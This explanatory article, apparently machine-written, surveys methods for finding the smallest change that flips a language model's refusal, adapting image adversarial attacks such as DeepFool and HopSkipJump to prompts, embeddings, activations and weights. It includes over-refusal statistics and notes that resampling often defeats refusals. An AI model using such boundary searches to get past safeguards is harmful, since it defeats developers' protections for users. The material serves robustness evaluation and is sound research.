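# Finding the smallest changes that flip a language model's refusal

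## Refusal boundaries and how to measure a small change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train chat assistants built on these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and to answer the rest. The refusal boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, where the model switches between refusing and complying. A minimal perturbation is the smallest change, by a stated measure of size, that moves an input across this boundary. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

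The idea predates chat assistants. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could alter the label an image classifier gave a photograph. They also studied the geometry of how far an image lies from the nearest point where its label changes. Language models complicate this because text comes in discrete pieces, so no edit can be arbitrarily small, and because a small change of wording can turn a request into a different one.

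### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the eight-billion-parameter models of Meta's Llama family, which many of the studies use, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer combines information from the tokens so far and outputs an updated list of numbers, called an activation. The activation at the last position represents the whole text, so studies of refusal often examine it.

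The model uses its final activation to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a score for how well that token would fit next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, change during training but not during ordinary use.

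Language models learn what to refuse in a later round of training, because the machinery described above contains no rule about it. In the simplest version, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers pair harmful queries with refusals and adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The model also learns to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears alongside refusals in the training data. Xue and colleagues trace the refusal of innocent queries to this wording.

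Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that OpenAI traditionally taught its ChatGPT models a refusal boundary, so that they either complied fully or refused outright depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An answer that stays general and leaves out the dangerous detail can then earn a good reward. This makes a boundary harder to locate, because the model's behaviour no longer has only two states.

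Counting refusals takes some care even in older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models complied fully with 17% of requests, complied partially with 4%, and returned a message that did not comply in 77% of cases. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request, so the user got an error instead of an answer from the model. Commercial systems often have such filters. Anthropic acknowledges that the separate classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model block some benign uses out of caution. Such a block marks a boundary of the whole product, which a search of the model's activations will not find.

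### Refusal as a probability

Most systems pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. We can therefore describe the model's refusal behavior with a function *r*(*x*), the probability that it refuses prompt *x*. A stated judge, usually another language model, reads each response and decides whether it counts as a refusal.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much the randomness matters in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They ran seven models on 2,650 prompts, first with greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, and then with random sampling at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much likelier. On average, 91.9% of the greedy refusals were still refusals under random sampling. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding produced at least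 one coherent answer that was not a refusal. If *r*(*x*) = 0.95 for a prompt, ten independent tries will give at least one non-refusal about 40% of the time.

Given a threshold *τ*, often one half, the refusal boundary is where *r*(*x*) crosses *τ*. In a continuous space, such as embedding space, the boundary is a surface. In text, there may be no prompt with a refusal probability of exactly *τ*, so the boundary runs between neighbouring prompts, one above the threshold and one below. The choice of *τ* affects every distance measured afterwards. An evaluator worried about users who try ten times should set it well above one half.

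### Where the model and the policy part ways

Developers' rules about what their models should refuse define a policy boundary, which the refusal boundary only approximates. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compares the refusal probability with a target *T*(*x*), which equals 1 if the policy calls for a refusal and 0 if it calls for an answer. The target jumps between 0 and 1, while the trained model's refusal probability changes gradually. The paper's example is a deployment that must refuse requests for targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election, so the policy boundary separates requests on the same topic. A different product built on the same model could have a different *T*, so a refusal that is correct in one product could be a mistake in the other.

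A model commits harmful compliance when it answers a prompt for which *T*(*x*) is 1, and over-refusal when it refuses one for which *T*(*x*) is 0. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that sound risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. The corresponding rates were 0.3% and 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, 40.7% and 11.7% for Airavata-7B, and under 1% on both for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, so a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts was essentially no help in predicting how it handled harmful ones. The harmful-compliance rates are less reliable than the over-refusal rates because they varied substantially with the choice of judge.

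Although that near-zero correlation holds between models, the two errors can trade off sharply within a single model. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, refusals of such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are innocent questions containing alarming words, also rose from 2% to 74%. The training had pushed the boundary outward almost everywhere. Reducing both errors at once requires changing the boundary's shape, and developers report mixed success. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor did, but also over-refused more. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reduced both errors.

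Over-refused prompts, the harmless ones that models tend to refuse, often lie close to the refusal boundary. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted the last-layer activations for three groups of prompts in two dimensions. The over-refused prompts often fell near the border between the benign and harmful clusters. This is only suggestive, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

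### The formal problem

Let *D*(*x*) be the decision on prompt *x*, "refuse" if *r*(*x*) is at least *τ* and "comply" otherwise. Let *q*(*x*) be the request that the prompt makes, and let *d* be a measure of distance. The problem is then:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′, subject to *D*(*x*′) ≠ *D*(*x*) and *q*(*x*′) = *q*(*x*)

The answer depends heavily on *d*. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sets out three options for text. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. Levenshtein distance, the usual edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so it also covers texts of different lengths. Semantic distance compares meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine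 of the angle between the two vectors. This distance varies with the choice of model, especially in specialised subjects.

These measures can disagree, even on a harmless prompt such as "List three rivers in Spain". If each word counts as one token, replacing "Spain" with "France" takes one edit, while rewording the prompt as "Name three Spanish rivers" takes four. The prompt about France is therefore much closer to the original by edit distance, although only the rewording keeps the meaning of the request.

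The condition *q*(*x*′) = *q*(*x*) is needed because the smallest edit that ends a refusal is usually one that makes the request harmless. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) produced pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on purpose, to trace which parts of a model contribute to refusal. It used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones with as few changes as possible, and in one case changing a single noun turned a request about weapons into a request about tools. An edit like that crosses both the refusal boundary and the policy boundary. The model's behaviour should change there, and a short distance is a sign that the model can distinguish between similar requests.

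The cases of interest are those where a change to the prompt crosses the refusal boundary but leaves the request the same. Yuan and colleagues give a possible example, in which two prompts ask for identical technical information but one is worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral version and refused the other. Whether the request is the same depends on what counts as part of it. A reader would infer a different intent from each prompt, and a policy may legitimately treat intent as relevant. No formula determines *q*, so in practice a person or a judge model has to decide, and that judgement adds error to any distance measured in text.

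### Four places to make a change

In the formal problem, *x* doesn't have to be text. The same search can change the model's activations or weights while the prompt stays fixed.

| Place | What changes | Usual measure of size | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters or tokens of the prompt | Edit distance, number of tokens substituted, or semantic distance | Black-box: send prompts, read answers |
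| Embeddings, or pixels in models that accept images | The numbers that enter the model | A norm: straight-line length (L2), largest single change (L-infinity) or number of entries changed (L0) | White-box for embeddings; any user can submit altered pixels, but efficient search relies on the weights |
| Activations | The lists of numbers between layers | L2 length of the added vector, often relative to the activation's own length | White-box, with the means to alter activations as the model runs |
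| Weights | The model's own parameters | L2 length of the weight change, or number of weights changed | A copy of the weights, or a service that retrains the model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as the unrestricted ability to observe a system's internal workings. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an outside auditor should have, partly because the same test still works after a developer changes the model's architecture. It also describes an intermediate level, in which the auditor sees the log-probabilities of tokens as well. This level is very useful for refusal research because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

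Yang and colleagues report results for all four places on one model, using changes that strengthen refusal. The model was an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before it answers. It gave unsafe answers to 37% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Forcing its output to begin with the word "Safety" reduced this to 4%. Putting a learned embedding of 4,096 numbers at the same point reduced it to 2%, and shifting the activations there reduced it to 7%. Retraining the weights with an existing method reduced it to 0.3%. These figures do not show which change was smallest, because one word, a vector of 4,096 numbers and an update to eight billion weights have no common unit. Distances can be compared only within a row of the table.

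### The first-token logit gap

A search needs some way of telling whether it is getting warmer, and the decision *D* is no help with that. It stays at "refuse" through one change after another and then flips, so a change that almost worked looks the same as a change that did nothing. Researchers therefore search on a smooth stand-in. The common choice is the logit gap at the first token of the answer:

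*g*(*x*) = logit of a refusing first token − logit of a complying first token

Yang and colleagues use "Sorry" and "Okay" as the two tokens. If their logits are 6 and 4, the gap is 2 and "Sorry" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Okay". If a small change to the embeddings reduces the gap to 0.5, greedy decoding still produces "Sorry", but the search has closed three quarters of the gap. Because *g* varies smoothly with embeddings, activations and weights, anyone with white-box access can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which *g* falls fastest. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a broader version, the log-odds of a whole set of refusal tokens against the rest of the vocabulary, because it registers shifts that a yes-or-no refusal rate would miss.

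In one setting, the first token was a very good sign of whether an answer was a refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, checked tens of thousands of answers and found that 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I", against 1.7% of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B, the shares beginning with "I" or "As" were 94.4% and 0.8%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the refusals were identified by matching phrases such as "I cannot", which begin with the token in question. Also, when refusals are rare, even a small share of the other answers can be a large group by comparison. Qwen refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 answers, and by these counts roughly two in five of its answers that opened with "I" or "As" were not refusals. For Llama, which refused more often, about one in eight of the answers that opened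 with "I" were not refusals.

The first token is a less reliable guide in other settings. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave models multiple-choice opinion questions and compared the option with the highest first-token score to the option in the written answer. The two disagreed 66% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 chat model, partly because the model went on to refuse, and 13% of the time in the largest. Those models date from 2023, but reasoning models have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that theirs opened the vast majority of responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal, so the first token is almost useless for predicting the outcome. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal score throughout the reasoning and found that in some models it stayed high until the last few tokens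 and then dropped abruptly, so reading a later position is not a simple fix.

Training a model to announce its decision only partly helps. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin every response with a special marker for refusing or responding, but notes that the message after the marker is not guaranteed to match it. Its refusal rates still came from a judge reading the answers. A boundary search can likewise use the gap as a guide, but should count a flip only after a judge has read the full answer.

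### What a distance adds to a pass rate

Developers already test thousands of refusals and usually report a percentage, which can't show much further improvement once it nears 100. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it introduced a harder set of test conversations because its standard ones had become relatively saturated. Two models that refuse every prompt in a test get the same score, even if one would answer after a two-word change and the other would still refuse after a twenty-word change. Measuring the margin, the size of the smallest change that flips a refusal, distinguishes them, although any such distance is limited in what it can show about safety. For over-refusal, a small margin is a better sign. If a legitimate request gets an answer after a trivial rewording, that suggests the refusal was an accident of phrasing and is probably easy to fix.

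Developers can also use the boundary's location to decide which training examples to write. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic that differed only in intent, so that the model should refuse one and answer the other, and added them to the training data. On pairs held back for testing, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

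## Algorithms that find the nearest boundary in a continuous input space

Researchers developed the main methods for measuring a margin on image classifiers, where a pixel value, unlike a word, can change by any amount. A classifier computes a logit for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest one. Like the first-token logit gap in a chat model, the difference between two labels' logits is positive on one side of the boundary, zero on the boundary and negative on the other side.

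### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) stated the problem in its standard form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, the goal is to find the perturbation *r* with the smallest L2 length such that the classifier labels *x* + *r* as *l* and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, then a leading image network, label photographs of other things as ostriches. The typical change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and hardly visible to a person. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example and the search for one an attack, even when developers run it on their own model.

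A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a maximum size for the change, usually written *ε*, and looks within that limit for the change that makes the model most confidently wrong. The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, moving every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely.

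A fixed-budget attack on a thousand images gives only the share it flipped at that budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that these distances also give the model's accuracy at every possible budget without another run. One can also estimate these distances by repeating a fixed-budget attack with smaller and smaller budgets until it fails.

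Neither kind of attack proves that no smaller change exists. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an attack's result as an upper bound on robustness. If a search flips the label with a change of size 2, the margin is at most 2 and may be much less. A lower bound requires a proof, or certificate, which takes quite different methods to produce.

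### A straight boundary

Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 and outputs one label where *f* is positive and another where it is negative. The boundary is the line where *f* = 0. At the point (3, 4), *f* is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so *f* falls by 5 for each unit moved in the opposite direction, and the boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away.

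Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general formula for the shortest change, where *w* is the list of weights, here (3, 4):

*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

The result is −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which leads to the boundary point (0.6, 0.8).

Other norms give different nearest points. The L-infinity norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate, so the shortest move lowers both coordinates equally. This reduces *f* by 7 per unit and reaches the boundary after 20/7. If only one coordinate may change, *x*₂ is the better choice because its weight is larger. It has to fall by 20/4 = 5, while *x*₁ would have to fall by 20/3, or about 6.67.

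| Rule for size | Smallest change | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (straight-line length) | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L-infinity (largest single change) | 20/7, about 2.86 | about (0.14, 1.14) |
| One coordinate only | 5 | (3, −1) |

Limits on the inputs matter too. If the two inputs were pixel values, which can't be negative, (3, −1) would not be a valid image. No change to a single coordinate would work, because reducing *x*₁ to 0 leaves *f* at 11 and reducing *x*₂ to 0 leaves it at 4. The restriction to valid inputs is much more severe in text.

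With more than two labels, there is a boundary between the current label and each of the others, and the margin is the distance to the closest one. The closest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. For example, if one label trails by 2 logits and the gap closes by 1 logit per unit of movement, its boundary is 2 units away. If another label trails by 6 logits but the gap closes by 6 per unit, its boundary is only 1 unit away.

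### DeepFool

A neural network's boundary is curved, but close to any given point a flat surface is a fair approximation to it. DeepFool applies the straight-line formula over and over:

1. Compute *f* and its gradient at the current point.
2. Treat *f* as if it were linear with that gradient, and move to the point where this linear version equals zero.
3. Check the real classifier's label. If it has not changed, return to step 1.

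For *f*(*x*) = |*x*|² − 1, where |*x*| is the distance from the origin, the boundary is a circle of radius 1. The nearest boundary point to (3, 0) is (1, 0), at a distance of 2. The length of each step is *f* divided by the length of the gradient. At (3, 0), *f* is 8 and the gradient is (6, 0), so the first step has length 8/6 and reaches (1.667, 0). There *f* is 1.778 and the gradient has length 3.333, so the second step has length 0.533 and reaches (1.133, 0). The third step reaches (1.008, 0).

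The error shrinks quickly because in this two-label case DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive straight-line approximations. But the point approaches the circle without ever crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2%. Here that increases the total movement from 1.992 to 2.032 and puts the point at 0.968, just inside the circle.

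"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" compares the method with earlier ones on several networks. On one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image, treating both as vectors of pixel values. The method of Szegedy and colleagues needed 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one. The fast gradient sign method was faster than both, but its perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's.

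Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It finds the nearest boundary point in the circle example because the gradient at every step lines up with that point, but it can fail on a parabola. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*₂ − *x*₁², and suppose DeepFool starts from (0, 2.5). The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight down and reaches the boundary at (0, 0) in one step, a distance of 2.5. It misses the boundary point (√2, 2), which is only 1.5 away, because the gradient at the start contains no information about the parabola's sides.

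### Correcting the angle

A more common problem in real networks is that DeepFool's total perturbation may meet the boundary at a slant, because each step follows the gradient at the current point. The shortest L2 perturbation always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, since otherwise a nearby point on the boundary would be closer to the start.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested DeepFool against this condition by measuring the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment. The average was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on the larger ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. DeepFool also tended to overshoot the boundary. On ResNet-18, they could shrink its perturbations to about nine tenths of their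 length before the flipped labels began reverting in large numbers.

SuperDeepFool alternates DeepFool with a correction. It runs DeepFool until the label flips and computes the normal at that point. It then keeps only the part of the total displacement from the original image that lies along the normal. If the corrected point has the original label again, DeepFool resumes from there. On ResNet-18, the average cosine rose to 0.72. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the median perturbation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while the average number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32.

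The shortest path to the boundary must meet it at a right angle, but longer paths can too. On the parabola, DeepFool's path straight down to (0, 0) already meets the boundary at a right angle, so the correction would leave the distance at 2.5 instead of reducing it to 1.5.

### Penalties and shrinking budgets

Carlini and Wagner treat the search as a trade-off between a small change and a changed label. In the L2 version they minimise

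‖*δ*‖² + *c* × max(*f*(*x* + *δ*), 0)

where *δ* is the perturbation, *f* is the amount by which the best other label's logit exceeds that of the label they want, and *c* sets the price of failing to change the label. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar penalty.

In the straight-line example, the minimum is at *δ* = −*cw*/2 as long as the label has not flipped. With *c* = 1, the search settles at (1.5, 2), where *f* is still 7.5 and the label is unchanged. With *c* = 1.6, it reaches (0.6, 0.8), the true nearest point. Raising *c* further makes no difference here, because the penalty is zero once *f* reaches zero.

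In a neural network, if *c* is too large, the first steps of the search go in whatever direction reduces the penalty fastest, almost regardless of the size of the change, and the search can end at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest *c* that flips the label usually works best. They look for it by binary search, trying 20 values and running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each, or 200,000 steps per image.

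They also tried seven penalty formulas, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Some formulas based on probabilities did badly because a confident classifier's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. The gradient is tiny at the start and grows roughly a millionfold on the way to the boundary, so no single value of *c* works throughout the search. Logits change much more evenly. For the same reason, the logit gap should be a better guide than the refusal probability in language models.

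Carlini and Wagner mainly targeted defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image, which showed that the boundary was still close and the earlier searches had missed it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how attacks soon broke several defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Those defences relied on gradient masking, which removes the useful gradients a search would follow but does not necessarily move the boundary. A small perturbation may therefore exist even when a search fails to find one.

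The fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues does away with *c*. It keeps a current budget *ε* and alternates between adjusting the budget and adjusting the perturbation:

- **Budget.** Until the label first flips, the attack sets *ε* from a straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary. After that it shrinks *ε* by a small percentage whenever the current point has a flipped label and enlarges it slightly whenever the label has reverted. The percentage itself shrinks as the run goes on.
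- **Perturbation.** The attack takes one gradient step towards the other label. If the result is larger than *ε*, it pulls the perturbation back to the nearest one within the budget, and it trims any pixel that has left the valid range.

In the straight-line example, the first estimate of the budget is 20/5 = 4, which is exactly right. With a curved boundary, the point zigzags across it while drifting towards a nearby spot where no small move helps. The method works for L2, L-infinity, L0 and L1 (the sum of the sizes of the individual changes). On many of the networks tested, it came within 10% of its final answer after 10 to 30 queries, and it rarely needed more than 100. A follow-up, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the size of the change so that the early steps can explore more freely, and tunes the attack's settings automatically.

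### Searching with yes-or-no answers

All these methods need gradients, and therefore white-box access. Someone who sees only the final label can still find a nearby boundary point, but needs many more queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from any image that already has a different label from the original. The attack tries small random moves that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps each move only if the label stays different. Over many repetitions, the image moves along the boundary towards the original.

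The discarded moves contain information, because each one reveals a direction in which the boundary is close. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well as the accepted ones. Each round has three steps:

1. **Bisect.** Take the line between the original image and the current differently labelled one, query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat until the two ends almost meet.
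2. **Estimate the normal.** From this boundary point, try a batch of tiny moves in random directions. Give each direction a weight of +1 if the label is different from the original and −1 if it is not, and average them. The sideways parts tend to cancel, which leaves a vector roughly perpendicular to the boundary.
3. **Step.** Move along that vector, away from the original label's side. If the label reverts, halve the step until it doesn't. Then bisect again.

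Stepping away from the original image helps because it changes the line along which the next bisection runs. With the straight boundary from before, an original at (3, 4) and a starting point on the other side at (3, −4), bisection finds (3, −1), at a distance of 5 from the original. If the estimate of the normal is perfect, it points along (−0.6, −0.8). Chen and colleagues' rule makes the first step as long as the current distance, which leads to (0, −5). Bisecting between that point and the original gives (1.67, 0), at a distance of 4.22. Another round reduces the distance to 4.07, and the minimum is 4.

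The estimate is much harder in an image with thousands of pixel values. Chen and colleagues start with 100 random directions per round and use more as the search proceeds. On a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJumpAttack's median L2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians at the same points were 2.78, 2.34 and 0.27. On larger photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, HopSkipJumpAttack's distance had not levelled off after 25,000 queries.

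Later work saves queries by skipping the bisection that finds exactly where each direction crosses the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance. If only one flips the label, that direction is better.

Bisection also assumes that the same input always gets the same answer. A chat model that samples its replies violates this assumption, especially near the boundary. One atypical answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs. Searching over text is harder still because two prompts usually have no midpoint.

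### How the methods compare

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran the gradient-based attacks on the same networks. The table shows the median L2 size of the perturbations and the average number of gradient computations per image. It covers two ordinary networks and one trained with a method, described below, that was meant to enlarge its margins.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network | ImageNet network, adversarially trained |
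|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14 gradients) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| Fast minimum-norm | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

The researchers were testing their own method, SuperDeepFool. The changes it finds are only slightly smaller than those from the fast minimum-norm attack, but it needs much less computation. The ranking also depends on the network. On a heavily defended classifier of handwritten digits, another attack, ALMA, found smaller changes than SuperDeepFool (a median size of 1.26 versus 1.37) but used 1,000 gradients instead of 52. The Carlini-Wagner attack flipped fewer than 5% of the images on that network.

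A distance in continuous space can be smaller than any change a user could actually submit. The distances for ordinary ImageNet networks are small enough for this to happen. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, an L2 length of 0.09 averages about 0.06 of one brightness level per value, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would round nearly all the values back to their originals. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with their own small perturbations and added a pixel-by-pixel search to repair the damage from rounding.

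Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *AttackBench*, covering 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately, and scored it by how close its perturbations came in size to the smallest that any of the attacks had found. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by L2 norm, the fast minimum-norm attack scored 90.8% and a widely used version of DeepFool scored 40.6%. Some of the researchers had helped design highly ranked attacks, including the fast minimum-norm attack.

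The most useful finding for measuring margins is that an attack's score can depend heavily on its implementation. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another library, largely because the library version used its passes on repeated restarts. No attack scored 100%, so the safest practice is to run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image.

The choice of attack can change how robust a model appears. Pintor and colleagues tested attacks on a digit classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small changes. Within 1,000 queries, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a median L2 distance of 4.22, and the fast minimum-norm attack found 1.23. An evaluator who used only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have overestimated the distance to the boundary more than threefold. However, that attack is normally given far more steps.

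### Training that enlarges the margin

Ordinary training tends to reduce margins. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the average distance from images to the boundary while networks learned. The distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while accuracy on new images was still improving. It was about the same for training and test images, so simple memorisation is not an obvious explanation. DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so the true margins may have been smaller throughout.

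Adversarial training counteracts the decline in margins. During training, an attack perturbs each image until the label flips or the change reaches a set limit, and the developer then trains the network to give the perturbed image its original label. This pushes the boundary past the perturbed image, and the next round attacks the new boundary. Mickisch and colleagues found that average margins stayed relatively high with this training in their experiments.

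Training a network on perturbed images is practical only if the attack is fast, because it has to run again for every image as the network changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the optimisation in the earliest attacks took too much computation for this, but faster attacks removed that obstacle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the ordinary images, then for another 60 on images perturbed by SuperDeepFool, with at most six rounds of the attack per image. The median distance to the boundary, as measured by SuperDeepFool, was 1.01, compared with 0.73 for a network that an earlier team had trained with a different attack and 0.09 for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The new network labelled 90.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and the earlier team's labelled 89.0% correctly.

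A larger margin in one norm may not carry over to another. The digit classifier that Pintor and colleagues measured was adversarially trained against L-infinity changes. Its median L-infinity distance was about 0.33, compared with 0.13 for an undefended network. But its median L2 distance was slightly smaller than the undefended network's (1.23 against 1.41), and its L1 distance was only about half as large. The two networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it does mean that robustness needs to be reported for a specific norm.

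Adversarial training has reduced but not eliminated the vulnerability of image classifiers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested six publicly available, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The best model labelled 95.7% of unaltered images correctly and about 82% under attack, while an ordinarily trained model fell from 94.7% to zero. These models are several years old, so models developed in 2025 or 2026 might do better. The measured accuracies under attack are also only upper bounds, because a stronger attack can lower them. When the researchers swapped SuperDeepFool into a standard suite of attacks, one model's accuracy under attack dropped from 66.4% to 62.5%.

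## Why the nearest boundary is far closer than a typical one

The attacks in the previous section use carefully chosen directions. A change in a random direction can also reach the boundary, but it usually has to be much larger, and the difference in size grows with the number of dimensions.

### Random and chosen directions

Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is 1 unit away at its nearest point. In a direction at angle *θ* to the shortest path, the boundary is 1/|cos *θ*| away, because only the part of a step that lies along the shortest path reduces the distance to the boundary. The formula uses the absolute value because some directions point away from the boundary and reach it only when reversed.

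A random direction in *d* dimensions can be written as a vector of length 1 with *d* coordinates, the first measured along the shortest path to the boundary. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/*d*. The first coordinate, which equals cos *θ*, therefore has a typical size of 1/√*d*. This puts the boundary roughly √*d* times as far away in a random direction as along the shortest path.

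With *d* = 10,000, the number of pixels in a 100 by 100 greyscale image, a random direction typically meets the boundary at a distance of order 100. About one direction in twenty meets it within 51 units, half meet it only beyond 148, and fewer than one in 10²² meet it within 10.

A search that can combine several random directions finds a much closer point on the boundary. All the combinations of 100 random directions form a 100-dimensional subspace, and the best direction in it is the one at the smallest angle to the shortest path. The squared cosine of that angle is a sum of 100 squares that average 1/10,000 each, so it is about 0.01. The cosine is therefore about 0.1, and the boundary is about 10 units away in that direction. For a random *m*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space, the distance is about √(*d*/*m*) times the shortest one.

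Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turn this into a theorem. Let ‖*r*\*‖ be the length of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and ‖*r*ₛ‖ the length of the smallest one inside a random *m*-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

√*ζ*₁ × √(*d*/*m*) × ‖*r*\*‖ ≤ ‖*r*ₛ‖ ≤ √*ζ*₂ × √(*d*/*m*) × ‖*r*\*‖

The correction factors *ζ*₁ and *ζ*₂ depend on *m* and on the chance of failure one accepts, but not on *d*. In the example the researchers plot, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once *m* reaches 250. For a single random direction they are much further apart, which matches the wide spread above.

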